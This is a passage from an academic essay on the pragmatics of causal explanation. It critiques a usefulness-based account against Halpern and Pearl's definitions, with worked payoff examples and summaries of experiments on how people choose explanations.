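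The numbers that Harding and co-authors choose do not quite produce the result, however. Replacing the roof is worth 0, and keeping it is worth −1 if thatch causes fires and 1 if it does not. The neighbour considers three models possible, and thatch is a cause in two of them, so keeping the roof has an expected value of −1/3. If he never makes mistakes, he will replace it without being told about the thatch, and he gains nothing from the news. The tendency appears only if he sometimes chooses badly (with β = 1, a literal-minded hearer gains about 0.15) or if a new roof is so expensive that he would otherwise have kept the old one. If keeping a safe roof is worth 3, for example, he gains 1 from the news.

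Their case against minimality is simpler. Bob finds that someone has drunk his milk. He knows it was Charlie, Dana or both, and he asks Alice, who knows it was both. Confronting exactly the right people is worth 1 to him, confronting only the wrong person is worth −1, and anything else is worth 0.

If Alice says "because Charlie drank it" and Bob takes this literally, confronting Charlie alone and confronting both Charlie and Dana look equally good to him, and his expected payoff is 0.5. If she names both, his payoff is 1. So she should name both unless the extra words lower her payoff by more than 0.5. If Bob expects her to do this, he will also take "because Charlie drank it" to mean that Dana did not.

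Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition excludes an answer that names every flatmate who drank the milk, because naming any one of them already explains why the milk is gone. It likewise excludes an answer that names both lightning and a match when either could have started a forest fire. But a person who wants to know all the culprits needs the longer answer.

Harding and co-authors say that almost any definition of actual cause would suit their account. But under the 2005 definition, the two flatmates together are not an actual cause, because each is a cause alone. We can fix this small problem by treating "because Charlie and Dana drank it" as two claims, one about each flatmate. This also rules out "because Charlie drank it and sneezed", since the sneeze was not a cause.

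The cost term can also distinguish between answers that state the same fact. If a short circuit caused a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year, "the short circuit caused it" is normally better than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused it", because it is easier to understand. The second answer may be better for someone who has heard about the event but does not know the term "short circuit". Halpern and Pearl's definition cannot distinguish between these answers, because both express the same value of the same variable.

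### What people choose to say

In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) tested whether people choose explanations for their usefulness. They asked 590 people to play a game show in pairs. Two switches turned on at random, the blue one with 80 per cent probability and the orange one with 20 per cent. In one game the pair scored a point only if both switches were on, and in the other a single switch was enough. The participant knew the scoring rule and the probabilities, while the teammate knew the rule but not the probabilities.

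In the first round, both players saw both switches turn on. The teammate, who was about to adjust one switch for the next round, asked why they had scored. The participant could answer "because the blue switch turned on" or "because the orange switch turned on", or say that both explanations were equally good. The researchers also varied whether the point counted for or against the pair and what the teammate could do to a switch. Each participant saw two of the resulting twelve conditions.

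The best switch to adjust depends on the scoring rule and on what the teammate can do. If both switches must be on to win a point, turning on the orange one gives an 80 per cent chance of winning it, against 20 per cent for the blue one. If either is enough, turning on either guarantees a point. If the pair loses a point when both are on, and the teammate can cut one switch's probability of being on to 10 per cent, the blue one is the slightly better choice, with a 98 per cent chance of avoiding the loss against 92 per cent for the orange one.

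The participants' explanations tended to name the switch that was best to adjust, and did not simply follow the usual preference for rare or common causes. But they did not care only about usefulness. A model that assumed they wanted only to be useful correlated with their choices at 0.61. A model that assumed they wanted only to be accurate, which gave them no reason to favour either cause, correlated at 0.47, and a combination of the two correlated at 0.81. In every condition, participants were more likely to express no preference when explaining than when choosing a switch to adjust themselves.

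This is evidence against a strict novelty condition. The teammate had seen both switches turn on and knew the rule, so under the 2005 definition there was nothing left to explain to her. However, participants could not reply that neither answer was an explanation, so the experiment does not show that they would have called these answers explanations unprompted. It also does not test the cause condition, because both switches were always causes. Participants' tendency to favour accuracy also counts against measuring goodness by usefulness alone.

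People seem to learn from explanations even when they already know the cited cause. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found in two experiments that people who knew the causal structure could infer from an explanation whether the cited cause was normal, and that people who knew how normal the cause was could infer the structure. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, treat such cases as violations of the novelty condition. They consider the defence that the real explanation is the causal information an answer conveys, not the known fact it mentions. They reply that this leaves unclear why an explanation should be minimal, since it is better for a hearer to be able to infer more.

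Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied explanations of how to do something. Fifty people wrote 1,200 messages to guide a partner to hidden treasure on 24 maps, and a program ranked the messages by how well a simulated partner did with them. Other participants rated the higher-ranked messages as more helpful, and another 150 people who navigated with the messages took shorter paths when they had better ones. A message's length predicted almost nothing about how helpful people found it. These results support the link between usefulness and perceived quality, but they have little bearing on answers to why-questions, because directions do not have to cite a cause.

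### What the change costs

Halpern and Pearl's conditions take a model, K and a candidate, and determine whether the candidate is an explanation. The communication-first account also needs the hearer's goals, the answers available to the speaker and the cost of each, and it gives the candidate a number for its goodness. It keeps one yes-or-no question, whether "because X" is true, but the answer depends on the actual setting, which the hearer does not know. A program that lists possible explanations for a detective can apply the 2005 or 2016 conditions directly, but it cannot calculate goodness until someone specifies what the detective will do with the list.

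If a good explanation is a useful one, its quality also depends on the hearer's goals. For Halpern and Pearl, two people with the same K have the same explanations, but on this view an answer can be excellent for one of them and worthless for the other. This matters less in practice because the same causal information often serves opposite goals. Harding and co-authors imagine a second neighbour who wants his house to burn down so that he can collect the insurance money. He needs to hear about the thatch just as much as the neighbour who wants to stay safe.

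More seriously, the formula for goodness doesn't require the answer to be true. Suppose a gas explosion destroyed a thatched house moments before sparks from a bonfire would have set the roof alight. Thatch is dangerous, and the neighbour will replace his own thatched roof only if he hears that thatch caused the fire. "Because the roof was thatched" is false, but it leads him to the right decision, so it scores higher than the true answer. The obvious repair is to let the speaker choose only among true answers, or to add a term for accuracy, as Kirfel and colleagues did in their model of the game show. Halpern and Pearl's definition doesn't require truth either, but at least it never ranks a false answer above a true one.

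Many people who want explanations have no decision to make and nobody to ask. Harding and co-authors suggest that a scientist working alone is trying to become able to answer a why-question from an imagined hearer with goals like her own. But if she only wants to know why something happened, so does her imagined hearer, and the account needs some other measure of how well an answer satisfies him.
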